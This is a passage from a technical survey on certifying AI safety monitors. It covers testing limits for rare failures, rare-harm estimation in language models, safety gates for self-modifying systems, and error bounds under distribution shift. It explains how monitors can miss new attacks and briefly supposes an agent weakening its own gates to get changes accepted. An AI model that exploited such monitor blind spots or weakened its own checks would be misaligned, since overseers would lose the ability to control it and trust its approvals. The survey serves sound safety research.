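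Butler and Finelli also examined running several separately written programs. Two monitors that each miss one danger in 1,000 would together miss one in a million if their misses were independent, and about 3,000 tests of each without a miss would support the individual rates. But if the second monitor misses 1% of the dangers that the first one misses, the joint rate is ten times higher. Supporting the one-in-a-million rate by testing the pair together again takes about 3 million cases. They concluded that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at these reliability levels. The same objection applies to a stack of guardrails, especially if they are trained on similar data.

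A team can also count evidence from outside the tests, such as experience with earlier versions. In a Bayesian calculation, a prior of a convenient form has the same effect as adding imaginary failure-free tests. To support a failure rate of one in a million, a team with 3,000 real cases needs a prior equivalent to about 2.99 million more. The real tests then supply only 0.1% of the evidence, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the prior is justified.

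Another reply, proposed in *Design for Validation*, is to build systems whose reliability does not directly depend on quantities that engineers can't measure accurately. For example, a complex program can run alongside a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. If the complex program fails once in 1,000 demands and the backup has a 99.9% chance of being fault-free, the pair fails at most once in a million demands, provided these two uncertainties are independent. But the 99.9% figure is a judgement based on proofs and reviews, and no practical amount of testing can confirm it.

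Ashmore (2014) shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, but he considers it unlikely to be practical in every case. This more limited defence of quantification is compatible with the 1993 argument, which is about extreme targets. Ordinary testing can verify a miss rate of 1%, or even 0.01%.

### Estimating rare harmful outputs

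The risk depends on both how often the model produces harmful outputs and how often the classifier misses them. If a model produces a harmful output in one of 10,000 responses and the classifier misses 1% of those, one response in a million is both harmful and undetected. A team can measure each rate with far fewer than 3 million cases, but it must measure the miss rate on harmful outputs from this model. Much recent research concerns the rate of harmful outputs, although *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) describes the field as at an early stage.

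Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The corresponding figures for Olmo-3-7B were 0.3% and 17.9%. These figures depend on an automatic judge, which has more chances to raise a false alarm as the number of samples grows. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response for 63% of requests, even if every response were safe.

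To reduce the number of samples, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They modify the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sample from the modified model, and weight each harmful answer by

$$\frac{\text{its probability under the original model}}{\text{its probability under the modified model}}.$$

The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's harm rate, provided the modified model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. On the reported benchmarks, this method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around $10^{-4}$. However, it does not give an upper limit on the harm rate. If the modified model rarely produces one important kind of harmful answer, most estimates will be too low, and it may be impossible to tell this from the sample.

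In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) instead change the model's weights and estimate probabilities as low as $10^{-9}$. For events rarer than $10^{-7}$ in their most verifiable setting, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the error stayed within 1.2 orders of magnitude in 95% of repeated runs for the average event, so an estimate of one in 100 million could be wrong by a factor of 16. That may be good enough for deciding which risks to investigate first, but it does not certify the failure rate.

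Searching for bad inputs works best when failures cluster. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. In one problem template, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. Sampling such inputs more often cut the model calls needed for the same precision by a factor of up to 156. Harmful requests have no comparable list of adjustable numbers, so the savings may not carry over to them.

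*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) explains a third technique, which replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be the last of six stages, each reached by 10% of the samples that reached the previous one. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used this technique to study excessively long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations. They also tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for excessive length. The technique requires a score that shows how close a response is to the event, which is easy to define for length but harder for danger. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution over token sequences, and they stress that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

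### Lower bounds that are certain

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, compute a guaranteed lower limit on the probability of harm. For a fixed prompt, a model's possible answers form a tree that branches at every token. The probability of reaching a branch is the product of the token probabilities along the way. If the safety check labels the text so far as harmful, every continuation counts as harmful too. The probabilities of the harmful branches found so far therefore add up to no more than the true probability of harm.

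The search follows branches that are likely and whose activations resemble those of harmful answers. If this heuristic works badly, the bound is lower but still valid. In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B received a request for the ingredients of an explosive, and the check flagged any answer that named one of three chemicals. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the best lower bound was about $6\times10^{-7}$. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found nothing harmful and gave a Clopper–Pearson upper limit of 4.9%, so the true probability could lie anywhere between two bounds that differ by a factor of about 80,000.

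The upper bound is high because 1,000 tokens were enough for only about 73 answers. More sampling would lower it, while more tree search can only raise the lower bound. A lower bound can prove that a model is not perfectly safe, but a safety certificate requires an upper bound. Errors in the safety check also carry over into the proof, and a list of forbidden words will flag some harmless answers.

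### Can a classifier approve self-modifications forever?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, considers an AI system that keeps proposing changes to its own parameters. A gate accepts or rejects each change. Let $m_n$ be the gate's miss rate at step $n$, meaning the probability that it accepts an unsafe change, and let $u_n$ be the probability that it accepts a safe one. Scrivens requires

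$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty} m_n < \infty \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} u_n = \infty.$$

The first condition leaves a positive chance that the gate never accepts an unsafe change, and the second ensures that the system doesn't all but stop changing. No fixed miss rate above zero satisfies the first condition, because even a rate of one in a billion adds up to infinity over endless steps. The gate therefore has to become stricter over time, and the question is how many safe changes it will then reject.

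Suppose the gate sees features $x$ of each change, with density $p(x)$ for safe changes and $q(x)$ for unsafe ones. If it accepts the changes in some region $A$, then

$$m=\int_A q(x)\,dx,\qquad u=\int_A \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx.$$

Hölder's inequality, which bounds the integral of a product, gives for any $\alpha>1$

$$u \le C\,m^{\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha},\qquad C=\left(\int \left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)^{\alpha} q(x)\,dx\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

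The constant $C$ is finite if safe and unsafe changes overlap enough that no region is overwhelmingly more typical of safe ones. A gate that accepts very few unsafe changes must then also accept few safe ones.

Suppose the miss rate is at most $c/n^k$ for some $k>1$. By the inequality, $u_n$ is at most $Cc^\beta/n^{k\beta}$. If $C$ is finite for a large enough $\alpha$, we can choose $\alpha$ so that $k\beta>1$, which makes the sum of the $u_n$ finite. The system then accepts only a finite number of safe changes on average, so the second condition fails.

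### Where the figure of 87 comes from

For a limited number of steps $N$, Scrivens fixes a risk budget $B$, the sum of the miss rates. He models safe and unsafe changes as two bell curves whose centres are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart. The best classifier then spends the budget equally over the steps, and its expected number of useful acceptances, if every proposed change is safe, is

$$U=N\,\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\right),$$

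where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a million steps, $B=1$ and $\Delta=1$, the permitted miss rate is one in a million per step and $U$ is 87.2. Scrivens compares this with 500,000 acceptances for a verifier, which assumes that the verifier accepts half of all safe changes.

The comparison is very sensitive to the separation $\Delta$. At $\Delta=0.09$, close to the largest value Scrivens measured on simulated robots, the same formula gives about 1.6 acceptances. At $\Delta=4$ it gives about 226,000, and at $\Delta=5$ about 597,000, more than for the verifier. The ceiling also assumes that the gate's error rates are known. Establishing a miss rate of one in a million would require testing the gate on about 3 million unsafe changes without a miss.

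Scrivens acknowledges several exceptions. If the miss rate falls more slowly, for instance as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, its sum is still finite, but the best classifier may satisfy both conditions. The theorem also does not apply if features separate the two classes perfectly, and may not apply if parameters take only discrete values. A system that stays far from any danger may need no gate, and a classifier may be good enough for a short deployment. Designers can also restrict the possible changes beforehand so that safe and unsafe ones do not overlap.

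### What the verifier assumes

Scrivens's verifier starts from a controller $\theta_0$ that keeps a robot at least a distance $M$ from every obstacle in a fixed set of scenarios. It also needs a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how far the robot's path can move per unit of change in the parameters. The verifier accepts a new controller $\theta$ only if

$$\|\theta-\theta_0\| < \frac{M}{L}.$$

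The path then moves by less than $M$, so the robot cannot hit an obstacle. The error is zero only if the starting controller has this margin, $L$ is a valid upper limit, and the scenarios cover what matters in deployment. The verifier could accept small changes around $\theta_0$ forever, but the system would never get far from it. To go further, the system has to check a new starting point with the resource-intensive safety test that the gate was meant to avoid.

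The contrast between classification and verification is also less strict than Scrivens claims. His theorem assumes that any region containing safe changes with positive probability also contains unsafe ones. But the verifier's ball around $\theta_0$ contains only safe changes, so this assumption is false for a classifier that sees all the parameters. Such a classifier could accept exactly the same ball. The theorem does apply to classifiers whose features don't distinguish safe changes from unsafe ones. The verifier succeeds because of the extra information in $M$ and $L$, which a learned classifier doesn't have by default.

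### The companion experiments

In *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), Scrivens tested 18 classifier set-ups on a 240-parameter neural network that steers a simulated robot around obstacles. All 18 failed his conditions. One deep network classified its training data perfectly, but its miss rates added up to 52, compared with 66 for its useful acceptances. Another gate, retrained every 50 steps, rejected everything after step 42. Classifiers also failed on three standard simulated robots, where the measured separations were between 0.059 and 0.091.

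The classifiers did poorly at this task, but their failures are weak evidence for the theorem. A finite run cannot show whether an infinite sum converges. Any classifier with a constant miss rate fails by definition, so Scrivens also counts a classifier as failing at a separation of 2.0, where it accepted 86.4% of safe changes and 18.5% of unsafe ones.

The verifier accepted 500 of 500 changes to the 240-parameter controller without an error. However, these changes were about 30 times smaller than those the classifiers had to judge, and at the classifiers' scale the verifier accepted nothing. Scrivens also let the system move further by repeatedly checking a new starting point. On a simulated arm with obstacles, four of five runs had no errors, but the fifth accepted six unsafe changes in 400 checks. For the arm, he had estimated $L$ from sampled perturbations, so it was not a proven limit.

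The largest experiment fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a language model, for 200 steps. The verifier approved 158 steps without calling the safety test, and the test, which used ten adversarial prompts, found no violations. In a second run with 50 prompts, the test rejected 20 of the 49 model versions it checked, and the final model failed it. A verifier's zero error rate therefore only means that it made no errors by the standard of its safety test, and a test with ten prompts leaves most of a language model's behaviour unexamined.

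### Self-modification and bounded capacity

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask instead when an agent that changes its own learning process can still learn reliably from finite data. They take the union of all hypothesis classes that the agent's modification policy could reach. They prove that, for cases drawn i.i.d. from a fixed distribution, a learning guarantee valid for every distribution exists if and only if this union has a finite VC dimension.

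Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately isn't enough, because infinitely many classes can together shatter samples of any size even if each contains only one classifier and so has VC dimension 0. An agent that keeps raising the degree of the polynomials it fits has the same problem. Each increase may improve its score on the available data, but the set of classifiers it can reach grows too large for any fixed amount of data to control.

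Wang and colleagues propose two gates. A change must lower the error on validation data by more than a set margin, and the new hypothesis class must lie within a family whose VC dimension the designers capped beforehand. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error by at least $\tau$, which limits the number of changes. If the initial error is 20% and $\tau$ is one percentage point, the agent can accept at most 20. The gates must also be protected from modification, since an agent could weaken them to get more changes accepted.

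The learnability result gives a condition under which statistical testing of changes works, so it does not imply that classifier-based gates must fail. Scrivens, by contrast, argues that classification cannot satisfy his two conditions when safe and unsafe changes overlap. He also wants useful changes to continue forever, while the two-gate rule stops once no large enough improvement in error remains. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the capacity argument to safety feedback and guardrails, because a finite number of corrections may no longer generalise if an agent's capacity grows without limit. This is a worst-case concern, like the VC lower bounds on sample size.

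## How much of the guarantee survives a change in the deployed distribution?

All the certificates so far assume that the deployed distribution $Q$ is the same as the distribution $P$ that supplied the certification sample. Both are joint distributions over inputs and their correct labels. If $Q$ differs from $P$, the certificate still bounds the error under $P$, but it bounds the error under $Q$ only if we know something about how the two differ.

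### Three kinds of shift

In covariate shift, the inputs change, but any given input is as likely to be unsafe as before. Users might start writing in another language, or a new version of the monitored model might give longer replies. In label shift, the share of unsafe cases changes, while unsafe cases look the same as before and so do safe ones. This could happen when a company opens an internal tool to the public. In concept shift, the inputs stay the same but a different set of them counts as unsafe, for example after the company rewrites its content policy. Huang, Ma and Michailidis (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift*, point out that changes in the inputs and in what they imply often come together. (Attackers who look for inputs that the classifier misses also cause a shift, but one aimed at its weaknesses.)

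Label shift does the least damage. The miss rate and the false alarm rate stay the same, and only their mixture changes:

$$R_Q - R_P = (\text{change in share unsafe}) \times (\text{miss rate} - \text{false alarm rate}).$$

Suppose a judge misses 10% of unsafe cases and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. If the share of unsafe cases rises from 5% to 30%, its true error rises from 2.4% to 4.4%. A team with separate certificates for the two rates can therefore bound the error for any share of unsafe cases.

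Poudel (2026), in *Regime-Arrival Uncertainty in Generalization Bounds under Distribution Shift*, applies the same identity to a setting that switches between calm and crisis periods, and tests it on 25 years of stock index data. A penalty based on the share of crisis periods that actually followed had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the change in error. An estimate made from the training data alone had no significant correlation with that change. The identity is exact, but using it before deployment requires a forecast of the future share of crisis periods.

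### The total variation bound

The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|.$$

"The classifier mislabels the case" is one such event. Its probability is $R_P$ under $P$ and $R_Q$ under $Q$, so

$$R_Q \le R_P + \mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality covers all three kinds of shift, because $P$ and $Q$ include the labels. It also can't be tightened without knowing more about the classifier. If a classifier errs on exactly the cases that have become more common, its error rises by the full distance.

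The bound is much weaker for safety than it looks. Suppose 0.1% of traffic is unsafe and a judge misses 2% of it. A new kind of attack, which the judge always misses, then replaces half of the unsafe traffic. Only 0.05% of all traffic has changed, so the distance is at most 0.0005, and the judge's true error rises by less than 0.05 percentage points, as the bound promises. But the miss rate is now

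$$\tfrac12\times 2\% + \tfrac12\times 100\% = 51\%.$$

We can also apply the inequality to the unsafe cases alone. The distance between the old and new distributions of unsafe cases is 0.5, so the bound on the miss rate is 52%, which is close to the actual rate. In general, if the share of unsafe cases stays at $p_1$, the miss rate can rise by as much as $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)/p_1$. With $p_1$ at 0.1%, a team must show that $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is at most 0.00001, or one case in 100,000, to rule out a rise of more than one percentage point.

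Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) note in *A theory of learning from different domains* that the total variation distance between arbitrary distributions can't be estimated accurately from finite samples. Two large samples of prompts may share almost no prompts even if they come from the same source, so a lack of overlap is not evidence that the source has changed.

Their first theorem separates changes in the inputs from changes in the labels. It bounds the deployed error by the sum of $R_P$, twice the total variation distance between the input distributions, and the average difference between the two labelling rules, measured on whichever distribution makes that difference smaller. (The factor of two is unnecessary. *Lecture 2*, a set of university slides by Tian (2024), gives a version without it.) If a new policy relabels 3% of inputs and nothing else changes, the error can rise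 by at most three percentage points.

### A divergence that depends on the classifiers

Total variation is defined over every possible event, including ones unrelated to the classifiers a team might use. Ben-David and colleagues replace it with a smaller quantity that can be estimated from unlabelled samples.

Write $D_P(h,h')$ for the probability that classifiers $h$ and $h'$ label an input from $P$ differently, and $D_Q(h,h')$ for the same probability under $Q$. Neither requires knowing the correct labels. For a hypothesis class $\mathcal H$, define

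$$\Delta = \sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal H}|D_P(h,h')-D_Q(h,h')|.$$

This is half the $\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H$-divergence. It is never larger than the total variation distance, because it is computed only over events of the form "these two classifiers disagree".

Next, let $h^*$ be the classifier in $\mathcal H$ with the lowest sum of errors under the two distributions, and call that sum the best joint error, $\lambda^* = R_P(h^*)+R_Q(h^*)$. If $h$ mislabels a case, then either $h^*$ mislabels it too or the two disagree. So

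$$R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h^*) + D_Q(h,h^*).$$

Moving the disagreement from $Q$ to $P$ costs at most $\Delta$:

$$R_Q(h) \le R_Q(h^*) + D_P(h,h^*) + \Delta.$$

And $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only if one of them is wrong, so $D_P(h,h^*)\le R_P(h)+R_P(h^*)$. Putting these together gives

$$R_Q(h) \le R_P(h) + \Delta + \lambda^*.$$

Any of the certificates in the earlier sections can limit the first term, $R_P(h)$.

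The VC dimension enters through the second term. With $m$ unlabelled inputs from each distribution, the team can compute the divergence between the samples, $\hat\Delta$. Ben-David and colleagues' theorem states that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\Delta \le \hat\Delta + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}}.$$

The factor $2d$ appears because two classifiers define each region of disagreement. With a million unlabelled inputs from each distribution and 95% confidence, the square-root term adds 2.3 percentage points for a class of alarm thresholds ($d=1$) and 7.2 points for the linear probe with ten inputs ($d=11$). For the probe with 4,096 inputs it adds 138 points, which makes the bound vacuous, and the term is far larger for a large network.

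Computing $\hat\Delta$ amounts to training a classifier to tell certified inputs from deployed ones. If it is right a fraction $a$ of the time on equal numbers of each, the shares of certified and deployed inputs in the region it labels as deployed differ by $2a-1$. An accuracy of 60% corresponds to a divergence of 20 percentage points. But $\hat\Delta$ is defined by the best such classifier among the regions of disagreement, and Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that finding it is computationally intractable for most reasonable classes. Training may find a worse one. Its accuracy would then underestimate the divergence, and the resulting upper limit would no longer be guaranteed.

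The third term, $\lambda^*$, depends on the correct labels under $Q$, so it can't be estimated from unlabelled traffic alone. It captures concept shift. If a new policy relabels 10% of inputs, every classifier is wrong about each of those inputs under one policy or the other, so $\lambda^*$ is at least 10%. $\lambda^*$ also depends on the hypothesis class. A larger class may contain a classifier that does well on both distributions, which lowers $\lambda^*$, but it also contains more pairs of classifiers that might disagree, which raises $\Delta$ and the VC dimension.

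Other versions of the bound replace this unknown with another. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes how to avoid $\lambda^*$ by using the two labelling rules in the derivation. The bound then includes the error that one distribution's rule would make on the other distribution, and measuring that error still requires knowing how the deployed cases should be labelled.

For the miss rate, the team would have to compare unsafe inputs under $P$ with unsafe inputs under $Q$, but unlabelled traffic doesn't show which inputs are unsafe. In the example with the new attack, $\Delta$ for all traffic is at most 0.0005, as small as the total variation distance.

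A few labelled deployed cases make a large difference. Ben-David and colleagues study training on a weighted mixture of errors, with weight $\alpha$ on deployed cases and $1-\alpha$ on source cases. The mixture's error differs from the deployed error by at most $(1-\alpha)(\Delta+\lambda^*)$, so the unknown term matters less as the team gives deployed cases more weight. If the team only wants a certificate, it can apply the exact binomial bound directly to deployed cases. For example, if the classifier misses six of 300 independently drawn unsafe cases, its deployed miss rate is at most about 3.9% at 95% confidence, without any assumption about $P$. But finding 300 unsafe cases takes a lot of work if they are rare.

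### The PAC-Bayes versions

The divergence $\Delta$ is the worst case over all pairs of classifiers, including pairs that training would never produce. In *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017) replace this worst case with an average over the posterior.

Their bound comes from an exact identity. Draw two classifiers independently from the posterior $\rho$ and give both the same case. The expected number of errors is $2R_\rho$. It is also the probability that exactly one of them errs plus twice the probability that both do. With only two labels, exactly one errs when the two disagree. So under any distribution,

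$$R_\rho = \tfrac12 D_\rho + e_\rho,$$

where $D_\rho$ is the average disagreement and $e_\rho$, the joint error, is the probability that both are wrong. Writing the identity once for $Q$ and once for $P$ and subtracting gives

$$R_{Q,\rho} \le R_{P,\rho} + \tfrac12\left|D_{Q,\rho}-D_{P,\rho}\right| + \left|e_{Q,\rho}-e_{P,\rho}\right|.$$

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the first term, and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the second, the disagreement term. Germain and colleagues prove that their divergence is never larger than the worst-case divergence. But estimating the third term again requires labels for deployed inputs. If every classifier in the posterior misses a new kind of attack, they all agree on it, so the disagreement term does not reveal the failure.

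The bound is useless for a posterior that puts all its weight on one classifier, as in Lamb and colleagues' certificates for language-model judges. A classifier never disagrees with itself, so the second term is zero and the third is the change in error that the team wanted to limit.

Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2015), in *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation*, take a different route. They keep the disagreement under $Q$, which unlabelled inputs reveal, and limit only the joint error. In its simplest form, the result is

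$$R_{Q,\rho} \le \tfrac12 D_{Q,\rho} + \beta\, e_{P,\rho} + \eta.$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest factor by which any kind of case has become more common, and $\eta$ is the share of deployed cases that could never have occurred under $P$. For example, suppose the posterior's classifiers disagree on 10% of deployed inputs and are jointly wrong on 3% of certified cases. If no kind of case has become more than four times as common and 1% of deployed cases are entirely new, the error is at most $5\%+12\%+1\%=18\%$. This version multiplies the source error instead of adding to it, so a posterior with a very small joint error can tolerate a large shift. However, $\beta$ depends on labels as well as inputs, so a team can estimate it from unlabelled inputs only by assuming covariate shift.

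Huang and colleagues extended the first bound to time series, where successive cases are not independent. The sampling margin then depends on how much each loss varies given all earlier cases. They use the bound to restrain updates to a forecasting model as new data arrive, and for this they replace the disagreement with a measure of how far predictions differ. The term for changes in the labels still cannot be estimated without deployed labels.

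### Why some assumption is unavoidable

A cleverer method might seem able to do without the unknown terms. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that none can in general. They considered any algorithm that receives labelled cases from $P$ and unlabelled inputs from $Q$, and three assumptions that might help it:

- $\Delta$ is small.
- $\lambda^*$ is small.
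- Only covariate shift has occurred.

Covariate shift together with a small $\Delta$ does not guarantee success, and neither does covariate shift together with a small $\lambda^*$.

One of their examples, adapted to a judge that gives each reply a danger score, shows why covariate shift is a weak assumption. Suppose the certified replies have scores 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99, all equally likely, and all are safe. The deployed replies have scores 0.02, 0.04 and so on up to 1.00, also equally likely, and all are unsafe. No score occurs in both groups, so a single rule can label every reply correctly, and covariate shift holds. Two thresholds disagree only on the scores between them, and the shares of the two groups in any such interval differ by at most 2 percentage points, so $\Delta$ is only 2%. Yet a threshold that flags nothing has zero error on the certified replies ($P$) and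 100% error on the deployed ones ($Q$).

The lowest joint error of any threshold is 98%, so the bound is $0+2\%+98\%=100\%$, which is exactly the deployed error. But an engineer looking only at the certified cases and the unlabelled deployed scores would see no sign of these errors.

The example is artificial, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that the problem is common. If the set of possible inputs is much larger than the two samples, they are unlikely to share any inputs, and any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift. Free text is like this, since most long prompts occur only once. For the covariate-shift assumption to be useful, the team must also assume that similar prompts have similar labels, under a notion of similarity that suits the classifier.

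Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the training and deployed distributions are related, the total sample required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of this sample can be unlabelled, and the number of labelled cases then depends on the VC dimension in the usual way.

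A popular engineering approach is to learn internal features that look alike for certified and deployed inputs, which makes the divergence small. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a counterexample in which the features match perfectly and the source error is small, but the classifier still fails on the deployed distribution. The features may pair unsafe deployed inputs with safe certified ones. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) likewise notes that reducing the divergence may not be enough if no classifier has a low error on both distributions.

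### Importance weighting

If only covariate shift has occurred, a team can correct the certificate instead of adding a penalty to it. Let $w(x)=Q(x)/P(x)$ be the factor by which input $x$ has become more common. Then

$$R_Q(h) = \mathbb E_P\left[w(x)\,\mathbf 1\{h\text{ mislabels }x\}\right],$$

so the average error on the certification sample, with each case weighted by $w$, is an unbiased estimate of the deployed error. This requires every deployed input to be possible under $P$. A new kind of attack that never occurs under $P$ has no finite weight.

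Large weights make the estimate unreliable, because a few cases then determine most of it. A common measure of this is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals $n$ if all the weights are the same. Suppose 95% of 1,000 certification cases are in English and 5% are in Spanish, but deployed traffic is half and half. The English cases get a weight of 0.53 and the Spanish cases a weight of 10. The effective sample size is 190, because just 50 Spanish cases have to represent half of the traffic. A Hoeffding bound that only uses the largest possible weight multiplies the margin by 10, from 3.9 to 39 percentage points. Bounds that use the variance of the weighted errors can be tighter.

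The effective sample shrinks quickly as the distributions move apart. If inputs are normally distributed and the mean shifts by $\mu$ standard deviations, the effective sample is a fraction $e^{-\mu^2}$ of the original. A shift of 1.5 standard deviations reduces 1,000 cases to about 105, and a shift of 2 reduces them to 18. With several independent features, the squared shifts add up, so shifting each of 20 features by half a standard deviation leaves about 7.

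Reweighting can also make a classifier worse. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and colleagues describe pairs of tasks that produce the same training data. Retraining on a reweighted sample greatly improves the classifier in one task and ruins it in the other, and the team can't tell from the data which task it has.

### Certificates with learned weights

In practice, nobody knows $w$, so a team has to learn it from unlabelled inputs. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network $\hat w$ for this purpose. They require its weights to average 1 and to reproduce the deployed averages of a few chosen features. A PAC-Bayes bound then applies to the weighted errors, and the deployed error satisfies

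$$R_{Q,\rho} \le (\text{weighted error on sample}) + (\text{margin}) + \mathbb E_P|w-\hat w|.$$

The last term is the bias from using the wrong weights. It doesn't shrink as the certification sample grows, and the team can't compute it without knowing $w$. The weights must also come from data independent of the certification sample.

An "anytime" certificate is supposed to hold at every sample size above a minimum, so a team can check it as data arrive and stop whenever it likes. Enabe and Provasi divide the possible sample sizes into ranges, each twice as long as the last, and give each range its own share of the allowed failure probability.

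The first test of the weights used simulated bell curves, where the true weights are known. A network trained without the constraints reproduced the right averages, but its individual weights were too inaccurate to meet the preset target. Adding the constraints reduced the inaccuracy by about a third, which was still not enough. The PAC-Bayes bounds held in over 99% of simulated runs, but these runs used the true weights.

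The tests on real data used learned weights. One task was predicting which customers of a Portuguese bank would accept an offer, with later months as the deployed distribution. The other was predicting income from US census records, with one state as the source and another as the target. The posterior covered only the last layer of the network. Enabe and Provasi capped the weights at 5 and computed certificates at 95% confidence without the bias term.

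| Source and target | Change in share of positive labels | Runs in which the certificate was true |
|---|---|---|
| New York to Vermont | about none | 100% |
| Texas to Wyoming | about none | 100% |
| California to New York | about none | 100% |
| Florida to Alaska | 6 points | 40% |
| California to South Dakota | 14 points | 30% |
| Bank, earlier to later months | 42 points | 0% |

The median certificate bounded the error at 29.8%, which is non-vacuous, but on half of the tasks the certificates were false far more often than the nominal 5% of the time. A tight certificate is therefore no evidence that its assumptions hold. The anytime version was true more often for California to South Dakota (77% of the time), mainly because it is looser, but almost never for the bank (2.5%).

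Enabe and Provasi attribute the failures to label shift. The pattern is consistent with that, but the share of positive labels can also change under pure covariate shift, if the inputs move towards regions where positives are common. Inaccurate weights could also have contributed, as could the cap of 5, which gives too little weight to inputs that have become much more common. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. The lesson for a safety team is the same in each case, because all of them affect the bias term that the computed certificates left out.

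### Transport distance and Lipschitz constants

Another way to limit the shift is to measure how far the inputs have moved. The Wasserstein distance between two input distributions is the smallest average distance by which one must move the inputs of the first to obtain the second. Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift*, combine it with a Lipschitz constant $L$, which limits how much the classifier's loss can change per unit of distance. If the Wasserstein distance is at most $\tau$, their bound is

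$$R_Q \le R_P + \tau L.$$

Here $R$ must be the average of a loss that changes gradually, such as one based on the classifier's score, because the plain error jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. Formal verification software can supply $L$ for a network, though the values may be loose.

The paper assumes covariate shift, but the bound doesn't follow from that assumption because the proof treats the label probabilities at two different inputs as equal. Take a classifier that always answers "safe", so that $L=0$, and suppose inputs below 0.5 are safe and inputs above 0.5 are unsafe. If all inputs move from 0.49 to 0.51, the labelling rule stays the same and $\tau$ is only 0.02, but the error rises from 0% to 100%, while the formula gives an upper limit of 0%.

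The bound does hold under a different assumption, that each input keeps its label as it moves. This may be reasonable when users reword the same requests and unreasonable when they ask for new things. Gokavarapu and colleagues report no experiments, only a one-dimensional example with a linear predictor, in which the penalty is the distance between the two samples multiplied by the predictor's slope. Whether the bound would be non-vacuous for a realistic classifier remains untested.

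Like total variation, the distance is an average over all traffic. If 0.05% of inputs move by 10 units and the rest don't move, $\tau$ is only 0.005, even if those inputs make up half of the dangerous ones.

### Certifying an update instead of an error rate

When a classifier faces new inputs, a team may consider test-time adaptation, which updates the model using unlabelled deployed inputs and can make it better or worse. *Certifying Whether to Adapt* (Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) gives a certified upper limit on the updated classifier's deployed error minus the existing classifier's. If this limit is far enough below zero, the team deploys the update. Otherwise it keeps the existing classifier.

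Their certificate is the sum of three parts. The first is a PAC-Bayes bound on the difference in error under $P$. The second accounts for the change in the inputs, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two input distributions, over a chosen class of smooth functions. The third accounts for changes in the labels, and the team must either assume its value or measure it with labels from deployment. Ariq and colleagues prove that inputs alone can't determine this value, because two deployed distributions can share an input distribution but have opposite labels, which makes every unlabelled sample equally likely under both.

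The second part comes in two versions. The "radial" version adds a penalty proportional to the MMD, whichever way the inputs moved, so an update that is worse under $P$ can never pass, even if the inputs have moved to where the update does better. The "directional" version keeps the sign of the change, so it can count such a move in the update's favour.

In a toy problem with two possible inputs, the update raised the error rate by 57.6 percentage points over the baseline under $P$ and lowered it by the same amount under $Q$. The directional certificate approved the update in all 1,000 repetitions, and the radial certificate approved it in none. Neither approved a harmful update. With eight possible inputs, the directional certificate approved updates that lowered the error rate by 80 and 40 points but rejected one that would have lowered it by 9.8 points.

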